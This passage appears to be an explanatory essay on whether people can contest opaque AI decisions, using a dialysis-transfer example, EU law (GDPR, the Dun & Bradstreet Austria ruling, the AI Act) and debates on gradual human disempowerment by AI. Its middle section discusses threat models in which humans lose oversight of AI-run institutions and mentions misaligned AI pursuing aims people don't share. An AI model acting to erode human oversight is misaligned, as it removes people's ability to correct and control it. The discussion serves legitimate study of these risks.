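Marwala says that a decision can be statistically optimal and still unjust if no one can explain it, contest it or answer for it. People can contest a decision in several ways, which require different amounts of understanding. For example, the hospital AI might transfer a dialysis patient's treatment to a town 60 kilometres away.

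| Her objection | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| The AI has her old address. | Which facts about her it used |
| The rule exempts people who can't drive, and she can't. | What the rule is |
| Distance should count for more than Q. | Why Q counts for as much as it does |
| She can't make that journey three times a week. | What the decision will do to her |

She can make the first and last objections even if nobody understands Q. Those objections might be enough to reverse the transfer, so people can contest some decisions without following the reasoning behind them. But she can't make the third objection properly, because neither she nor the authority knows what Q measures. If patients could object only to facts and effects, the authority might correct many individual decisions without ever reconsidering the rule that produced them.

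Giving a reason also commits a decision-maker to following it in similar cases. If the authority says that it moved her because patients who live alone have priority at the nearer unit, the next patient who lives alone can claim the same priority. If it says only that Q was high, nobody can tell whether it is treating similar patients alike.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

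In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what those words mean. A mobile phone company, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, had refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain data about her equally, but would not say more, citing trade secrets. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good.

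The Court ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. It reasoned that people can't make full use of their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain its calculation even if it is complex. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

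The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems, which includes understanding their capacities and limitations, interpreting their output correctly, and overriding or stopping them. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems has a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision.

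These rights mostly protect individuals from decisions about themselves. The woman in the valley might be able to demand an explanation if the AI removed her from a waiting list, but probably not for the closure of a clinic, because that isn't a decision about her personal data. A plan the board votes on also might not count as "solely" automated.

Even where the law applies, an authority might be able to meet some of its duties when nobody can give an understandable reason for the decision.

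| Duty | Could an authority meet it without an intelligible reason? |
|---|---|
| Let the person contest the decision (GDPR, Article 22) | In form. An official could hear her and overrule the AI, but couldn't say whether its grounds were good. |
| Explain the procedure and principles applied (GDPR, Article 15) | Only if a court accepted an account of which changes would have altered the result. |
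| Allow human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | In part. Staff could override and stop the AI, but might not interpret its output correctly. |
| Explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Perhaps, if "Q was 63 and the limit is 60" counts as meaningful. |

The second row matters most, because the Court said that a judge could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. The hospital staff can already produce such an explanation by rerunning the plan with different inputs, even if they don't know whether the decision had good grounds.

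It also lets the authority choose what to tell her. If the AI uses 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient, there are 30 ways to change one fact and 435 ways to change two, and many of these might reverse the decision. The authority could tell a patient that a different address would have moved her up the list, without mentioning that being younger would have too.

If judges read the ruling strictly, an organisation that can't intelligibly state the principles it applies can't lawfully make such decisions by machine, so the law would limit the use of opaque AI. If they accept any accurate account of what would have changed the result, decisions based on Q could continue. The Court didn't have to settle this because Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its scoring was secret, not that it was beyond human understanding.

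### Institutions that stop needing people

Rights like these protect people only as long as institutions have a reason to respect them. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people could lose influence without any sudden disaster. Machine learning helps more with goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, than with the goals people care about, such as preventing crime. For now, people can steer society by thinking and talking about the future they want, but Christiano expects human reasoning to become weaker compared with what machines learn by trial and error, until easily measured goals determine where society goes.

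In the discussion after the post, Christiano adds that videos of the world might still look fine to people at that stage. To see that something was deeply wrong, they would have to engage with facts beyond human comprehension. If so, people might no longer be able to raise even the dialysis patient's simplest objection, that a decision will have bad effects.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason why institutions might stop listening even to people who understood what was happening. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. In the United States, payments for labour are about 60% of GDP and consumer spending is about 70%. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to become less responsive to them. A state that lived on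 taxes from AI companies might become less responsive for the same reason.

Understanding could decline at the same time. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could eventually write laws that suit machines better than people and that citizens could not navigate without an AI. Elections might continue while voters gradually lost influence over what governments did.

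Bargaining power doesn't depend on understanding, though. Nurses who can't follow Q can still strike until the board reopens a ward, while an authority that needs nothing from its residents can ignore even those who understand Q perfectly. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, teaching people the AI's concepts would not be enough to keep them involved.

Their critics doubt that everyone would lose power this way. The online essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that some people would still own capital, that governments could tax whatever AIs earned, and that leaders with truthful AI advisers would get plenty of warning. It concludes that power would probably become concentrated in a few people, unless the AIs are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims people don't share. The essay's rough guess is that all people losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as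 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

These objections are limited comfort to the woman in the valley, who is no better able to take part if a few dozen officials and executives keep their power while she loses hers. The claim that aligned AI would decide better than people is the argument from good results applied to a whole society.

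Carl Shulman makes a different objection in the discussion of Christiano's post. He thinks a halfway condition would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the damage, while people who had lost that ability would go on to lose nearly all control of the future. Christiano accepts that the intermediate period could be brief.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out social conflict. The feedback loops in these scenarios only make matters worse, but real societies also reflect on what is happening to them, resist it and change course. They may do so before the technology arrives, because they expect it. Jedlička claims only that the future could unfold in more ways than these scenarios allow, not that resistance would succeed.

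Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that companies that profit from replacing people would use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Which side is right may depend on how visible the loss is. People will probably protest if a clinic closes, but they might not if an AI gradually changes how it interprets the law.

### When only a few people can follow

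People may not all lose the ability to follow an AI's decisions at once. For some time, a few specialists may understand a system that governs everyone else.

*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes how useful such specialists can be. When OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in May 2026, nine mathematicians verified the argument and put it into a form that others could build on. In an earlier case, researchers worked out how a small neural network did modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network had converted addition into rotation around a circle, and the researchers could see this only because they already knew the mathematics.

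Park worries that the United States is training too few people who could do such work. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Together with the loss of skills among people who rely on AI, these cuts could leave very few people who understand these systems.

Danaher's argument is based on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that public procedures need a justification that the people subject to them can understand, even if experts would make better decisions. Danaher argues that requiring human review of algorithms would probably replace algocracy with epistocracy, because ordinary citizens and judges would depend on a small group of specialists to tell them what an algorithm had done, and would rarely feel confident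 enough to disagree.

Danaher concedes that people already rely on experts in most public decisions. He sees this as a compromise that should be improved on if possible, and thinks a wider gap between experts and citizens could make it unworkable.

Whether people can take part depends largely on whom the experts work for. If 20 people in the region can follow Q, and the firm that sells the AI employs 14 of them and the health authority the other six, the woman in the valley has nobody independent to ask. If four of them worked for a court, a newspaper or a patients' group, one could testify on her behalf. Park proposes public institutions with their own access to AI models and data, so that the people who judge these systems don't depend on the companies that build them. Governments would have to pay enough to compete with those companies for the same few experts.

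### Remedies and what they cost

Citizens could have their own AI advisers. Marwala argues that an AI powerful enough to make important decisions can also scrutinise them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests, and *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* predicts that such representatives could fix many of the problems with oversight. An adviser to the woman in the valley might find the outdated address, work out what would have changed the decision and write her appeal.

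Danaher was sceptical of a version of this idea. Companies and governments have far more data than individuals, and most people would have to trust somebody else to build their adviser. They might also defer to it without understanding any more than before. He cites chess teams that paired people with computers, in which top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often.

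The volume of objections is also a problem. If each of the region's 1.2 million residents had an adviser that submitted a 3,000-word objection, the authority would receive 3.6 billion words. One person working full-time would need about 190 years to read them. The authority would presumably have its own AI read and summarise the objections, so AIs would be writing to each other on behalf of people who had read very little of the exchange. That could still protect residents' interests, as a good lawyer does, but residents would take part mainly by choosing their adviser and saying what they wanted.

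Governments could instead refuse to delegate decisions that nobody can explain. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and a requirement that AI systems or their outputs be highly understandable. They acknowledge that such limits often mean giving up benefits, and that the more benefits are lost, the more people will try to get around the limits. If only some countries adopted them, the countries with the strongest economies might be those whose people had the least power. Danaher adds that such limits may be very hard to introduce once opaque systems are already in use.

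Applying the limits only where people most need reasons would preserve more of Q's benefits. An authority could use Q to forecast how many beds it will need next week, but require an intelligible reason before it closes a clinic or refuses someone treatment. It could also publish how much the requirement worsens results. If the best intelligible plan gave an average wait of 23 days in simulations and the plan based on Q gave 21, residents could decide whether a plan they could argue with was worth waiting two more days.

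Park's narrower proposal is to make AI systems state the claims an important decision depends on in a form that other software can check. This would help with exact claims about budgets or travel times. Park accepts that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or address a badly specified question, so a proof wouldn't show residents whether the plan was fair.

Slower decisions would give people time to learn and object. The authority could announce every major change three months before it took effect. If a change would save two lives a month, six more people would die during the delay. Emergencies would need an exception, and officials who disliked objections might call ordinary changes urgent. Waiting also wouldn't help anyone understand Q if it were beyond them, although they could use the time to argue about its effects.

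Finally, people could try to improve their own minds. Danaher discusses drugs and brain implants that might help people process more information or control their biases. Modest improvements, which would bring more people up to about the best human level, could narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but they wouldn't help with systems that even the best human minds can't follow.

Danaher therefore thinks the most viable solution may be to restrict governments by law to systems that the ablest people could review, and to use enhancement to give more people that ability. But the enhancement technologies would have to arrive in time, reach people who couldn't afford them and come with a good deal of public education. People who didn't want a brain implant would also have to choose between getting one and falling behind their neighbours in public debate.

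More radical changes, such as merging human minds with the algorithms, might let people follow anything the AI did. Danaher considers this highly speculative and doubts that the idea of an individual moral agent would survive it. The woman in the valley might then understand why her clinic had closed, but she might no longer be a separate person with her own objection.
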